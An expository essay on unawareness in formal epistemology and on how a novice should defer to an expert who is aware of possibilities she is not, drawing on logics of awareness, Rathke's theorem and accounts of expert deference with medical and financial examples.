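# Deferring to an Expert Who Is Aware of Possibilities You Are Not

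## What does it mean to be unaware of a possibility?

A primary physician who refers a patient to an oncologist expects the oncologist to think of things that could help the patient and that the physician has never thought of. He usually cannot say what those things are. *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness* (Halpern and Rêgo, 2006) uses this example to introduce a state of mind that earlier logics could not express. It also gives a similar example from finance, in which an investor lets a fund company manage his money because the company is aware of more issues in the market than he is, though he could not list the issues he is unaware of.

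Referrals like these are common and seem sensible, but they are hard to explain on the usual account of advice. That account assumes that adviser and client have the same possibilities in mind, and that the adviser has better evidence about which of them is true. The physician cannot weigh in advance the treatments he hopes the oncologist will suggest, because he cannot name them. What makes it rational for him to rely on her, and what should he believe once she has spoken? Philosophers, economists and computer scientists study such questions under the heading of "unawareness". Schipper's (2014) handbook survey, *Awareness*, traces the first formal treatment to a 1988 paper by Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern.

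### Possibilities, credences and information

Suppose a patient has been coughing for two months. She can think of two diseases that might explain it, bronchitis and asthma. Her doctor can also think of sarcoidosis, in which clumps of inflamed cells form in the lungs and sometimes in other organs. The patient has never heard of it. Assume for simplicity that exactly one of the three is the cause.

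The patient's possibility space is the set of possibilities over which her beliefs and plans are defined. It contains only bronchitis and asthma. Her credences are her degrees of belief, expressed as probabilities. Suppose her credence is 0.6 in bronchitis and 0.4 in asthma. These add up to 1, as probabilities over a complete list must, which leaves no probability for any other disease.

Information is evidence about which of the possibilities already in her space is true. Under conditionalisation, the standard rule for updating on information, her credence in B after learning A should equal her old credence in "A and B" divided by her old credence in A. If a breathing test rules out asthma, her credence that she has bronchitis should rise from 0.6 to 1. She has then reasoned correctly but may still be wrong, because the test did not rule out sarcoidosis.

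Hearing about sarcoidosis differs from ordinary learning. Steele and Stefánsson point out in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* that ordinary learning constrains someone's credences over a given possibility space, whereas becoming aware of something new changes the space itself. This change is called awareness growth.

### Unawareness, ignorance, ambiguity and probability zero

Someone who is unaware of a possibility has no attitude to it at all, whereas being aware of it means being able to conceive of it and take it into account, even without knowing whether it is true. *Expert deference as a belief revision schema* (Roussos 2020) compares unawareness to what people mean when they say they have never heard of something. For example, someone who knows nothing about South African politics has no opinion on whether the Democratic Alliance, a party there, has a future in Johannesburg,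 which is different from thinking it unlikely. In a formal model, her credence function assigns numbers to a set of propositions that does not include this one.

In everyday English, "I was aware of the red light" just means that I knew it was red, but the formal literature distinguishes being unaware of something from not knowing whether it is true. In *Unawareness*, Schipper (2014) describes unawareness as a lack of conception rather than a lack of information. He illustrates this with a firm whose shares are worth $100. The owner has thought of a lawsuit that would take $20 off the price but does not know whether it will come, so he is ignorant of a fact. He has never thought of an innovation that would add $20, so he is unaware of it. A potential buyer has thought of the innovation but never of the lawsuit. Each is aware of a possibility that the other is not, so an expert is not always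 the more aware party. A patient, for example, may have thought of the dust in her workshop when her doctor has not.

Ambiguity differs from both. The economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where a person can assign probabilities to everything that might happen, from situations where she cannot. Schipper adds unawareness to that distinction. Under ambiguity, the person has the whole list of possibilities but has trouble assigning probabilities to them. A patient whose doctor offers her an untested drug may know that it will help, harm or do nothing, but have no basis for saying how likely each is. The patient who has never heard of sarcoidosis has an incomplete list, and she may not notice any difficulty.

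The contrast with probability zero takes more care, because someone who is unaware of a lawsuit and someone who is sure that it will not happen may act alike. Neither buys insurance against it. Schipper (2012), in *Awareness-Dependent Subjective Expected Utility*, describes choices that would tell them apart. A buyer of a firm can sign one of three contracts, identical except for their treatment of a possible lawsuit:

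- Contract 1 makes the buyer responsible for the lawsuit.
- Contract 2 makes the seller responsible.
- Contract 3 also makes the seller responsible, and the buyer pays the seller extra if no lawsuit comes.

Contracts 1 and 2 differ only if the lawsuit happens, so a buyer who gives it probability zero will be indifferent between them. Contracts 2 and 3 differ only if it does not happen, so to be indifferent between those as well, she would also have to give "no lawsuit" probability zero. That is impossible, because the two probabilities must add up to 1. So a buyer who is indifferent between all three must be unaware of the lawsuit, rather than certain that it will or won't happen. The case depends on her missing the clause among many pages of legal text, as Schipper supposes, because reading it attentively would make her aware of the possibility.

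The example rests on a principle known in the literature as symmetry, that anyone who can think that a claim is true can also think that it is false. In an example from Schipper's handbook chapter, if you can entertain the thought that the mould *Penicillium rubens* has antibiotic properties, you can also entertain the thought that it has none. Knowledge and certainty do not work this way, since nobody can know both a claim and its negation. The patient who is unaware of sarcoidosis has no view on whether she has it.

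The difference between being unaware of a possibility and giving it probability zero also matters in practice when giving advice. Asking "have you considered…?" can change the mind of someone who is unaware, but not of someone who is already certain that the possibility is false, because the question contains no evidence. Evidence would not change her mind either, at least under conditionalisation, because a credence of zero stays at zero whatever she learns, so long as she gave what she learns some probability beforehand.

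### Three ways of being unaware

Writers use "unawareness" in different senses. *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness* (Fritz and Lederman, 2016) distinguishes three: failing to attend to something, lacking the concepts needed to think of it, and being unable to process it.

Their example of inattention comes from a Sherlock Holmes story. Holmes draws Inspector Gregory's attention to what the dog did in the night-time, and Gregory replies that it did nothing, which was the clue. Gregory had not been attending to the dog's silence, but he had every concept he needed and understood the remark as soon as he heard it. By contrast, a person without the concept of a black hole cannot think about black holes however hard she concentrates. Inability to process is a separate problem. For example, a very long sentence built entirely from "not", "and" and "the dog did nothing in the night-time"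 could be true by logic alone. Gregory has all the concepts in it but might still be unable to work out that it is true.

An expert can cure a client's inattention immediately by naming the possibility she overlooked. A missing concept takes longer, because the client doesn't yet know what the name means. Holliday (2024), in *A partial-state space model of unawareness*, gives an example from game theory. Someone may understand the claim that two players will reach a Nash equilibrium, in which each plays a best reply to the other, without having the concept of a correlated equilibrium, a broader notion that lets players coordinate on a shared signal. Telling her that every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium is of little use until someone has taught her what the second term means. If the problem is an inability to process, naming doesn't help. The expert can break the argument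 into shorter steps, or the client can find more time or a computer. Otherwise, she has to take the result on trust.

Roussos notes that many real cases fall somewhere between inattention and the lack of a concept. The patient's unawareness of sarcoidosis is one of them. The word meant nothing to her, so she had not merely overlooked the disease. But she knows what diseases and lungs are, and one sentence from the doctor gives her enough to form a credence. She still understands far less than he does. She can now ask how likely sarcoidosis is, but she could not say what a scan should show.

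Different rules also apply to the three meanings. Fritz and Lederman remark that you know the universe contains more than four stars, though you probably weren't attending to the number of stars until you read this sentence. So if awareness means attention, people know many things they are unaware of. Schipper takes it as natural that knowing something implies being aware of it, which is right if awareness means the ability to think of it. Someone who needs advice can often ignore this distinction, because her plans account for neither a disease she has overlooked nor one she could not have conceived of. But the distinction matters for how much a short conversation with an expert can help her.

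### How awareness grows

The philosopher Richard Bradley distinguishes two kinds of awareness growth, refinement and expansion, and illustrates them with the weather. In Roussos's version, you begin with two possibilities for tomorrow, rain and shine.

Refinement splits a possibility you already had into finer ones. Suppose you have considered only rain and shine, and then realise that temperature matters too. You now have four possibilities: rainy and warm, rainy and cold, sunny and warm, and sunny and cold. You still think there will be either rain or shine. Expansion adds a possibility outside all those you had considered. Suppose instead you learn from a weather app that there may be a hurricane, which you take to be distinct from both rain and shine. "Rain or shine" then no longer covers every possibility you are aware of, and "no rain" now means "shine or hurricane" rather than just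 "shine".

Refinement can split some possibilities and leave others unchanged. If a doctor tells a patient that asthma may or may not be allergic, this splits asthma into two possibilities and leaves bronchitis as it was. The patient can keep her credence of 0.4 in asthma and divide it between the two forms. Adding sarcoidosis, a disease she was unaware of, is harder. Her credences already add up to 1, so any credence she gives sarcoidosis must come from the possibilities she already had. According to *Awareness revision and belief extension* (Roussos 2024), orthodox Bayesian theory doesn't determine how much should come from each.

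The line between expansion and refinement is less firm than the weather example suggests, because it depends partly on how a person divides up the possibilities she already has. Mahtani (2020), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, imagines a guest in a flat who hears singing from the shower. She believes that only the landlord and his tenant Bob live there, so she treats "the singer is Bob" and "the singer is a tenant" as equivalent. Then it occurs to her that there could be another tenant. It is correct to say that this expands her space if the original possibilities were "landlord or Bob", and also correct to say that it refines her space if they were "landlord or tenant". Similarly, if the patient had sorted coughs into infectious and non-infectious ones, the doctor's mention of sarcoidosis, which is not classed as an infection, would have refined her second category instead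 of expanding her list.

### What an expert may have in mind that a novice does not

So far, the possibility someone is unaware of has been a state of the world: a disease, a lawsuit or a hurricane. Builders know of many such possibilities that their clients do not. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (Francetich and Schipper, 2025) includes the examples of an economics professor who hires a contractor to remodel her house and a government that buys a novel weapon system. Both buyers may be unable to conceive of everything that affects the contractor's costs.

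An expert may also be aware of more options. The patient who knows only of waiting and taking antibiotics may have no idea that a surgeon can take a small sample of lung tissue for examination. She could be unaware of this option even if she had thought of every disease she might have. An expert may also be aware of more outcomes. Sarcoidosis can inflame the eyes, and a patient who has heard of the disease and every treatment for it may never have considered that it could damage her sight.

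An expert can also be aware of an argument that a novice has missed, without having any extra state, option or outcome in mind. For example, a tenant understands two clauses of her lease, and her lawyer sees that together they release her from a repair bill. The tenant already knew every fact the lawyer uses, but she had not thought of putting the clauses together. Standard models handle this badly because they identify a proposition with the set of states in which it is true. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) compares "it is raining or it is not raining" with "the axiom of choice implies that every vector space has a basis". Both are true in every possible state, so on the standard view they are the same proposition, but a person who has never studied set theory will treat them very differently.

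Having a concept often makes a person aware of many related possibilities. A doctor who has the concept of an autoimmune disease, in which the body's defences attack its own tissue, can consider a whole family of diagnoses, along with their tests and treatments. A patient without the concept can consider none of these diagnoses, and hearing one named makes her aware of only that one.

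## How can someone know that an expert thinks of things she cannot?

Suppose the physician tries to write down what he expects the oncologist to add. Once he names a drug, he has thought of it himself, so it cannot be something only she is aware of. If he writes nothing, it is hard to see what he knows. But he seems to know something, since he sends his patient to an oncologist and not to a dermatologist.

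People often know that something of a certain kind exists without knowing which thing it is. A raffle organiser, for example, knows that some ticket will win but not which one. The physician's knowledge is similar, except that the organiser could list every ticket, while he cannot list the candidates. To describe his state of mind, we need a logic that can refer to things he is unaware of without implying that he can name them. Halpern and Rêgo build such a logic by adding "there is" and "every" to Fagin and Halpern's logic of awareness.

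### Knowing that there is something, without knowing what

Fagin and Halpern's logic describes a situation by a set of states, or ways things might be, and records which of them each person considers possible. It also gives each person an awareness set at each state, which is a list of the sentences she is aware of there. It has three operators:

- K_i φ (implicit knowledge) means that the sentence φ is true in every state that person i considers possible.
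- A_i φ (awareness) means that φ is in i's awareness set.
- X_i φ (explicit knowledge) means that both of these hold.

People implicitly know a lot. The patient who has never heard of sarcoidosis implicitly knows that she either has it or does not, because that is true in every state. But she does not know this explicitly and could not act on it.

Halpern and Rêgo add variables that stand for sentences. "There is an x such that the oncologist is aware of x" is true if replacing x with some sentence makes "the oncologist is aware of x" true. The replacement cannot contain "there is" or "every". Otherwise, checking whether "every sentence is true" is true would require checking that same sentence again, and the check would never end.

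Let i be the physician and j the oncologist, and write ∃x for "there is an x such that", ∧ for "and" and ¬ for "not". The logic can now separate two claims:

- K_i ∃x(A_j x ∧ ¬A_i x): the physician knows that there is something she is aware of and he is not.
- ∃x K_i(A_j x ∧ ¬A_i x): there is a particular thing of which the physician knows that she is aware of it and he is not.

Suppose he considers two states possible. In one, the oncologist has heard of a new drug but not of a new form of radiotherapy. In the other, the reverse is true. He has heard of neither, and otherwise they are aware of the same things. In both states she is aware of something he is not, so he has the general knowledge. But he lacks the particular knowledge, because she has heard of each treatment in only one of the states.

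The physician cannot name the drug, although whoever writes down this model can, so it may seem odd that he "considers possible" a state described with a word he lacks. *Dynamic Awareness* (2020), a later paper on logics of this kind, explains that an agent understands at some level that there must be propositions it is unaware of, without really understanding what they denote.

### The investor and the broker

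Halpern and Rêgo's own example has an investor (person 1), a broker (person 2) and a single state, which is the only one that either of them considers possible. Two facts matter. The NASDAQ share index is more likely to rise than to fall tomorrow (p), and Amazon will announce a huge increase in earnings tomorrow (q). The main sentences in the two awareness sets are these:

| Sentence, true in the example | In the investor's set? | In the broker's set? |
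|---|---|---|
| p | Yes | Yes |
| q | No | Yes |
| The broker is aware of q and the investor is not | No | Yes |
| There is something the broker is aware of and the investor is not | Yes | No |

Since all four sentences are true in the only state there is, both men implicitly know all four. What they know explicitly therefore depends only on their awareness sets. The investor explicitly knows that the broker is aware of something he is not, but he does not explicitly know this of any particular thing. In symbols, X_1 ∃x(A_2 x ∧ ¬A_1 x) is true and ∃x X_1(A_2 x ∧ ¬A_1 x) is false. With K in place of X, both would be true, because the investor implicitly knows even that the broker is aware of the Amazon announcement. This implicit knowledge does not help him decide whether to hire the broker. The investor's case therefore depends on what he can put into words as well as on the raffle-like contrast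 between "some" and "which".

The broker's position is stranger, because he explicitly knows of a particular thing that the investor is unaware of, but does not explicitly know that there is such a thing. The general sentence is missing from his set. Halpern and Rêgo grant that this may seem unreasonable, and suggest requiring that anyone aware of an instance also be aware of the matching "there is" sentence. The converse requirement would make the investor's state of mind impossible.

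The example proves that the investor's state of mind is coherent, but it does not explain how he came to be in it. Halpern and Rêgo put the general sentence in his awareness set, and it counts as knowledge because they made it true. A real investor may be mistaken, because the broker he hires may have nothing to add. The logic can cover him too if we drop the optional assumption that whatever a person knows is true and read K as belief.

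Halpern and Rêgo also give axioms and rules for the logic. They prove that these are sound, meaning that every sentence one can derive from them is valid (true in all the models), and complete, meaning that one can derive every valid sentence. Completeness requires an infinite supply of basic sentences like p and q. But the logic is undecidable, which means that no program can work out for every sentence whether it is valid, although a program could list the valid sentences one by one and eventually reach any given one. This hardly matters to the physician, whose reasoning is short, but it matters more to anyone who wants software to check such reasoning automatically.

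### Why earlier models could not express this

In the models economists had been using, awareness is "generated by primitive propositions", which means that a person is aware of a sentence exactly when she is aware of every basic sentence in it. If she is aware of p and of q, she is also aware of "p or q", "not p" and "I do not know whether q".

The patient cannot explicitly know that she is unaware of sarcoidosis. To know it explicitly, she must be aware of the sentence "I am unaware of the possibility that I have sarcoidosis". That sentence contains the basic sentence "I have sarcoidosis", so she must be aware of that too, which makes the longer sentence false. The same argument applies to anything else she might be unaware of, because the earlier languages had no expression for "there is something", and so every sentence about her unawareness had to mention what she was unaware of.

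The sentence "there is something I am unaware of" avoids the problem because it contains no basic sentence. But under the old rule, everyone would be aware of it, including people who have never thought about their own limits. Halpern and Rêgo consider this unreasonable for many applications, and offer a weaker rule under which a person may or may not be aware of the sentence.

### Being unsure whether there is anything to add

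Often the physician only suspects that the oncologist has something to add. Halpern and Rêgo (2009) explain in *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness Revisited* why the 2006 logic handles this badly. The standard assumption is that people know what they are aware of, so the physician has the same awareness set in every state he considers possible. If all states also share one language, that set covers the whole language in all of these states or in none of them. So, if awareness is also generated by primitive propositions, he must be certain that he is aware of everything or certain that he is not.

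They solve this by giving each state its own language. In one state the language may contain only the treatments the physician has heard of, while in another it contains more. His awareness set is the same in both states but is complete only in the first, so he can wonder which state he is in.

*A Logic for Reasoning about Knowledge of Unawareness* (Ågotnes and Alechina, 2014) keeps this idea but replaces the variables with two operators. C_i means that person i has full awareness, and R_ij means that j is aware of everything i is aware of. X_1 ¬R_21 then means that the investor explicitly knows he is not aware of everything the broker is aware of. R_12 can be false at the same time, so that each person is aware of something the other is not, as when the patient has thought of the dust in her workshop and her doctor has thought of sarcoidosis.

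A program can decide any sentence in this logic using memory that grows only polynomially with the sentence's length. The tradeoff is that the logic cannot express some useful claims, such as that the investor knows there is something the broker explicitly *knows* and he himself is unaware of. Clients usually care about what an expert knows as well as what the expert is aware of. The patient, for example, would like a doctor who can find out whether she has sarcoidosis, not just one who has heard of the disease.

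*Interactive Awareness of Unawareness* (Schipper 2022) deals with both claims in a framework closer to the one economists use, where people know events (sets of states) instead of sentences. The framework has several state spaces, some with richer descriptions than others, and a person who is unaware of something reasons within a poorer space. Schipper adds a "domain of discourse" to each state, which may include events that the state's own space is too poor to describe. He illustrates this with a German who hears an Inuit say that "muruaneq" fell today. The German does not know that the word refers to a soft, deep snow, but he realises that he is missing something. Schipper also recalls attending economics seminars as a student in Bonn, where he could not make sense of the speakers' statements and realised how much he was unaware of.

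In this framework, as in the older models, nobody knows, of a particular event, that she is unaware of it. But she can know that there might be something she is unaware of. In one of Schipper's examples, a person will consult an expert only if she knows that he is aware of something she is not. Two states in the model look the same to her in every respect she can describe and differ only in their domains of discourse. In the state with the larger domain, she knows that the expert is aware of more than she is, so she consults him.

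In another example, one expert is aware of both p and q but does not know whether either is true, while a second has never thought of p but knows whether q is true. The client is unaware of both p and q, yet she can know that the first expert has the wider awareness and that the second knows something the first does not. She may then have reason to hire both. In medicine, the two experts might be a generalist who can suggest many diagnoses and a pathologist who can confirm or rule out one of them.

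Schipper assumes that every statement in the domain of discourse is meaningful to someone with enough awareness. A client in his model who hears unfamiliar words can therefore be sure that they mean something. Real clients can't be sure of this, because an adviser may use jargon that means very little.

These formulas also leave out relevance, which matters in an actual referral. A plumber is aware of things the physician has never thought of, but they don't help a cancer patient. The physician needs to know that the oncologist is aware of something relevant, and he needs a way to think about that thing without naming it.

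*Partial Awareness* (Halpern and Piermont, 2018) gives the example of a woman shopping for a computer who has read a magazine article about quantum computers. She knows that they can factor whole numbers faster than ordinary computers, but has never heard of the qubit states on which they depend. She can still know that some property makes a computer a quantum computer, and she can reason about what such a machine would be worth to her. In the same way, the physician can think of what he lacks as "whatever oncologists now use for this kind of tumour". This description is enough for him to choose a specialist, but not to choose between treatments. Similarly, if either of two properties could make a machine a quantum computer, the shopper cannot ask for the one she would prefer unless she has some other way to pick it out, such as the name of a company whose machines have it.

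### Rathke's limit on knowing that one does not know everything

A recent theorem seems to count against all of this. Rathke (2026), in *Knowing that you do not know everything*, argues that a rational agent cannot know whether she knows everything. Let Ω be the set of all states, and for any event E let KE be the event that she knows E. Rathke assumes only two things about knowledge:

- **Truth:** KE is contained in E. If she knows something, it is so.
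- **Monotonicity:** if E is contained in F, then KE is contained in KF. She knows the consequences of what she knows.

Ω is the event that always happens, like "it is raining or it is not". Most models include Necessitation, the assumption that a person always knows Ω. Rathke does not make this assumption, and interprets ¬KΩ, the event that the person does not know Ω, as the event that there is something she does not know.

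We can prove that she can never know ¬KΩ. By Truth, K¬KΩ is contained in ¬KΩ. Since ¬KΩ is contained in Ω, Monotonicity implies that K¬KΩ is also contained in KΩ. But no state belongs to both KΩ and ¬KΩ, so K¬KΩ is empty.

This proves only that she can never know that something is missing. Rathke argues that she also cannot know that nothing is missing, because K¬KΩ is empty in either case, so she cannot tell which case she is in by reflecting on her own ignorance. This step is less secure, because if nothing is missing, KΩ is the whole of Ω. Then K(KΩ) is also the whole of Ω, and in the model's own terms she does know KΩ.

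She can, however, know that she did not know everything in the past. Rathke shows that this is possible if at first there is no state in which she knows E, and she later learns E. Similarly, a patient who has just heard of sarcoidosis can see that her list of diseases was too short yesterday. The theorem still applies to her now, so she cannot know that something is missing from today's list.

Every event is contained in Ω, so by Monotonicity someone who does not know Ω (¬KΩ) knows nothing. The theorem therefore amounts to the claim that a person who knows nothing cannot know that she knows nothing. The investor is not a counterexample, because although he knows that there is something he is unaware of, he also knows about the NASDAQ.

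The proof also does not carry over to Halpern and Rêgo's logic. Explicit knowledge in their logic does not satisfy Monotonicity, because the investor explicitly knows p but not "p or q", since he is unaware of q. Implicit knowledge does satisfy Monotonicity, but in the 2006 logic it also satisfies Necessitation, so ¬KΩ is empty and the theorem is trivially true.

### Learning from past surprises

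None of these logics explains why the physician should think he is missing something. Rathke's point about learning suggests that he should because he has often discovered that he had been missing something. Grant and Quiggin (2009) formalize this argument in *Inductive reasoning about unawareness*.

They need induction because their model rules out the more direct route, which is for someone to believe that there is something she is unaware of. In the model, people believe whatever is true throughout their own picture of the situation, and that picture contains only propositions they are aware of. A claim about propositions outside it is undecided, so nobody can believe it. Halpern and Rêgo avoid this result by letting a person consider states that contain more propositions than she is aware of.

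Grant and Quiggin count a claim as supported by historical induction if a person believes that it was true at some time in the past and does not believe that it was ever false. The claim "there is something I am unaware of" is supported in this way for anyone who has become aware of something new, because she can look back and see that the claim was true before, and she has never been in a position to believe that it was false.

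This is a low standard, as Grant and Quiggin acknowledge. A single past surprise is enough, and support means only that she should regard the claim as possible, not that she has to believe it. The requirement that she has never found the claim false also adds little, because in this model nobody can ever find that she is aware of everything, whereas someone who thinks that all ravens are black might come across a white one. How often surprises occur would be better evidence. Grant and Quiggin mention that a claim which held many times might count as more likely than one which held once, but they do not develop the idea.

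Grant and Quiggin also argue by induction from other people. I can see that others are unaware of things I am aware of, and there is no one I believe to be aware of everything. So I am probably unaware of some things too. By the same reasoning, if I am aware of things you are not, the reverse may well be true. Grant and Quiggin use this to justify a cautious rule for trading with people who may have thought of something you have not.

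The argument works equally well for anyone, so it gives the physician no reason to pick the oncologist. It also supports the claim that his barber is aware of something he is not, and the oncologist could use it to conclude that the physician is aware of something she is not. The argument depends on treating people as alike, but the physician refers his patient because he thinks he and the oncologist differ when it comes to cancer.

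He can do better by applying historical induction to the oncologist herself. Suppose she has replied to several of his referrals by proposing treatments he had never heard of. He then knows that, on those occasions, she was aware of something relevant that he was not. Grant and Quiggin's definition also applies to this claim, and it supports the view that the same is true now. This induction gives him no reason to think the same of his barber, who has no such track record with tumours.

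But each of her letters also makes him aware of more treatments, so after enough referrals he may have heard of most of what she can suggest. Past surprises are therefore better evidence that she still knows of treatments he doesn't, if her letters surprise him as often as they used to or if he has reason to think that her field keeps producing new treatments.

The record also includes only the possibilities she has added, not those he is aware of and she is not, so it cannot establish that she is more aware overall. He does not need to establish that to refer a patient, because he can tell her whatever he has thought of. He only needs good reason to believe that she is aware of something relevant to this patient that he is not aware of.

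## How does deferring to wider awareness differ from deferring to better evidence?

If the physician has good reason to think that the oncologist is aware of something relevant, he has a reason to ask her, but this doesn't settle whether he should believe her answer. Philosophers have exact accounts of when to replace one's own opinion with someone else's, though they developed them for experts who have better evidence or respond to it better. The case of the patient who has been coughing for two months shows how far these accounts apply to an expert who is aware of more possibilities.

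### Adopting an expert's credences

The patient's credence is 0.6 in bronchitis and 0.4 in asthma. Suppose a doctor has examined her. On the standard account, she defers to him about a proposition H if, for every number x that he might report,

P(H | the expert's credence in H is x) = x.

P stands for her own credences, and the vertical bar means "given that". If he tells her that his credence in bronchitis is 0.9, hers should become 0.9 too. Some writers use this rule to define an expert. Roussos quotes Haim Gaifman's 1988 definition, on which an expert is someone whose probability you would adopt merely from knowing what it is. Roussos remarks that this definition doesn't help anyone find an expert.

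The rule also constrains what she believes before he speaks. If she thinks his credence in bronchitis is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.3, her own credence must be the average, 0.6.

Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, points out that someone who follows this rule defers to two things at once. She defers to the expert's information, and she defers to his judgment, meaning the way he forms opinions on the basis of that information. The two can come apart. A weather forecaster who is drunk may have all the data and respond to it badly. A sober forecaster may lack a crucial fact, for example that you have secretly been seeding the clouds. If she puts the chance of rain at 5%, you should not copy her. You should adopt the credence she would have if she knew about the seeding. Elga calls an adviser whom you treat in this way a guru:

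P(H | the adviser's credence function is P′) = P′(H | X),

where X is the information you have and she lacks.

Wider awareness does not fit neatly into either better evidence or better judgment. A forecaster who has never heard of hurricanes may have every available measurement and judge the relative chances of rain and sunshine perfectly. We could call not thinking of hurricanes a fault of judgment, but both formulas for deference would still assume that she and her listener have credences in the same propositions.

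Suppose the doctor's credences are 0.4 in bronchitis, 0.2 in asthma and 0.4 in sarcoidosis, and he mentions only the first two numbers. The patient cannot adopt both, because her credences in the two diseases must add up to 1. If she copies his 0.4 for bronchitis, she must assign 0.6 to asthma, which is three times his figure.

Treating the doctor as a guru doesn't help. Elga assumes for simplicity that a person's total evidence is the strongest proposition she is certain of. The patient is certain that she has bronchitis or asthma, so this would count as information that the doctor lacks. His credence in bronchitis, given that she has one of the two, is 0.4 divided by 0.6. She would end up with two thirds in bronchitis, one third in asthma and nothing in sarcoidosis, because the formula counts a gap in her awareness as evidence. Elga notes that one can drop the simplifying assumption and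 take evidence as basic. That would block this result, but it would not give her a credence in sarcoidosis.

### Handing over the decision

People often let an expert decide without asking for her credences, as the investor in Halpern and Rêgo does with his fund company. In *Deference Done Better*, Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) base their account of deference on a preference of this kind. They propose that you defer to an expert if you would prefer to make any decision with her opinions instead of your own, as if you were giving her power of attorney. They call this principle Value.

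They abandon the standard rule, which they call Reflection, because some experts are modest, meaning that they are not certain that theirs are the opinions to defer to. This reason has nothing to do with awareness. The best-informed doctor in a hospital may not be sure that he is the best informed. If a patient finds out that he is, she knows something he doesn't, so she should not simply adopt his credences. A popular repair, New Reflection, is to adopt the credences he would have after learning that he is the one to defer to.

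Dorst and colleagues show that this repair is too weak. Suppose you give two possibilities, a and b, a credence of 0.5 each, and the supposed expert always gives 0.8 to whichever is false. If he learned that he was the expert, he could work out which possibility was true, so you satisfy New Reflection. But if he chose a bet for you that pays 1 for picking the true possibility and loses 1 otherwise, he would always lose, whereas your expected winnings from choosing yourself are 0. Value rules out deferring to him, but it allows you to defer to a modest expert who gives 0.9 to a when a is true and 0.8 to b when b is true, since he would always win the bet.

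Dorst and colleagues prove that Value is equivalent to Total Trust, the principle that, for any quantity, if you learn that the expert's estimate is at least t, your own estimate should be at least t too. They also prove that both are equivalent to expecting the expert's estimates to be more accurate than yours on a very wide range of accuracy measures. Expecting this on one popular measure, the Brier score, is not enough.

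All of this assumes one fixed set of possible worlds, over which the novice and the expert both have credences. An option is a function that assigns a utility to each world, and a decision is a finite list of options from which the expert chooses. For the patient, the worlds are bronchitis and asthma, and the options are waiting and taking antibiotics. This leaves out the possibility of sarcoidosis and the option of having a tissue sample taken. A theorist could use a larger set of worlds that includes sarcoidosis, but the model would then give the patient credences over that set, as though she had already thought of sarcoidosis.

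Dorst and colleagues also consider deference about a single question. For example, you may trust the forecaster about tomorrow's weather but not about whether to throw out old bananas. Limiting deference to one question doesn't remove the difficulty, because they model a question as a way of dividing up the worlds, and "Which disease is it?" still has two answers for the patient and three for the doctor.

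The patient can still want the specialist to decide for her, even about options she could not list. Power of attorney is useful partly because nobody can list in advance everything that may come up. But her preference would not rest on the comparison of expected utilities that defines Value, and the proof that links this comparison to accuracy would not apply to her.

### Treating what an expert says as evidence

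The patient could also do without any special rule for experts and treat the doctor's statement as one more piece of evidence. Suppose he says that his credence in bronchitis is 0.8. She thought beforehand that there was a 0.5 chance of his saying exactly this if she had bronchitis, and a 0.25 chance if she had asthma. By conditionalisation, her new credence in bronchitis is

(0.6 × 0.5) / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.25) = 0.75.

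Roussos raises four objections to this method, which statisticians call supra-Bayesianism. One is the cognitive burden of needing a credence about every number that every expert might report on every proposition. Another is that the answer depends on priors that deserve little weight, such as the patient's guess of 0.6 once a doctor has examined her. A third is that the method responds too little to the testimony itself. The doctor said 0.8 but the patient arrived at 0.75, and she would have stayed at 0.6 if she had thought him equally likely to say "0.8" whichever disease she had.

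Supporters of the method have replies to these three objections. Someone who catches a ball does no trigonometry but moves as if she had, and a rational person might likewise end up with the right credences without calculating them. Roussos accepts this as a way of interpreting behaviour, but doesn't think it helps a policymaker who wants to know how to respond to a scientist's report. The reply to the objections about priors and sensitivity is that the method lets the patient take into account everything she knows about this doctor and the circumstances in which he spoke. This is more of an advantage when she has doubts about him.

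The remaining objection is that the novice may be unaware of possibilities the expert considers. Roussos thinks it is almost part of the meaning of expertise that experts regularly talk about things novices have never heard of. The patient has never heard of sarcoidosis, so she has no credence in "I have sarcoidosis" or in "the doctor's credence that I have sarcoidosis is 0.4". The method requires both credences.

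The standard rule of deference does better on the other three points. It makes her credence match the number the expert gives, makes her own guess irrelevant, and replaces many separate judgments with one. It seems to have the same trouble with awareness, since it too contains a credence in H. A defender could reply that the rule doesn't describe an opinion she already holds, but a disposition to adopt whatever number the expert gives for whatever he reports on.

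Roussos grants that this might work for the reported proposition, but argues that it fails for anything connected to it. If your weather app surprises you with a 30% chance of a hurricane, you also need to reconsider whether your car is safe outside, which requires a credence that the car will be damaged given a hurricane. You cannot explain this credence as a disposition to respond to evidence, because you have learned only that the app gives a hurricane 30%, not that there will be one. Similarly, the patient can copy the doctor's 0.4 for sarcoidosis, but she cannot work out from that number how likely her eyes are to suffer or whether she should stay out of her workshop. Roussos's own model first adds the new proposition to the novice's possibility space and then applies the expert's number.

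### Three advisers

An expert usually has both wider awareness and better evidence, which makes it hard to see what each contributes. Suppose the patient can talk to three people. A technician has given her a breathing test, but he can think only of bronchitis and asthma. A medical student who lives with her has heard of sarcoidosis, but knows only what she has told him about her symptoms. A lung specialist has heard of sarcoidosis and also seen a scan of her lungs. Her eyes have been sore for the past week, which she thinks is due to tiredness.

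The standard account fits the technician well. He tells her that his credence in bronchitis is 0.9, and she gets a better idea of which of the two diseases she is considering is more likely. She has to trust that he ran the test properly and read the result correctly, which are matters of information and judgment in Elga's sense. She still has something to defer to after he has spoken, because she cannot read the chart herself. If he taught her to read it, she would depend only on his measurement.

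They may both be confident and wrong, since neither has thought of sarcoidosis. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) argues that any number an expert gives is conditional on a frame that the expert chose. An intelligent listener should ask what he left out, and asking doesn't mean she has misunderstood the technical material. She may also know better than he does what is at stake for her. If she earns her living by fine woodwork, for example, a disease that could damage her sight matters more to her than it would to most patients. If the technician can't say what else could cause her cough, she might then look for someone who can.

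The student gives her a new possibility but hardly any evidence about whether it is true. He does pass on a little information, because she has to trust him that the disease exists and can cause a cough. Beyond that, she has almost nothing to defer to, since he has no better idea than she does of how likely it is. But if he adds that sarcoidosis can inflame the eyes, her sore eyes become evidence for it. She had noticed them before he did, and all she lacked was awareness of the disease they might point to.

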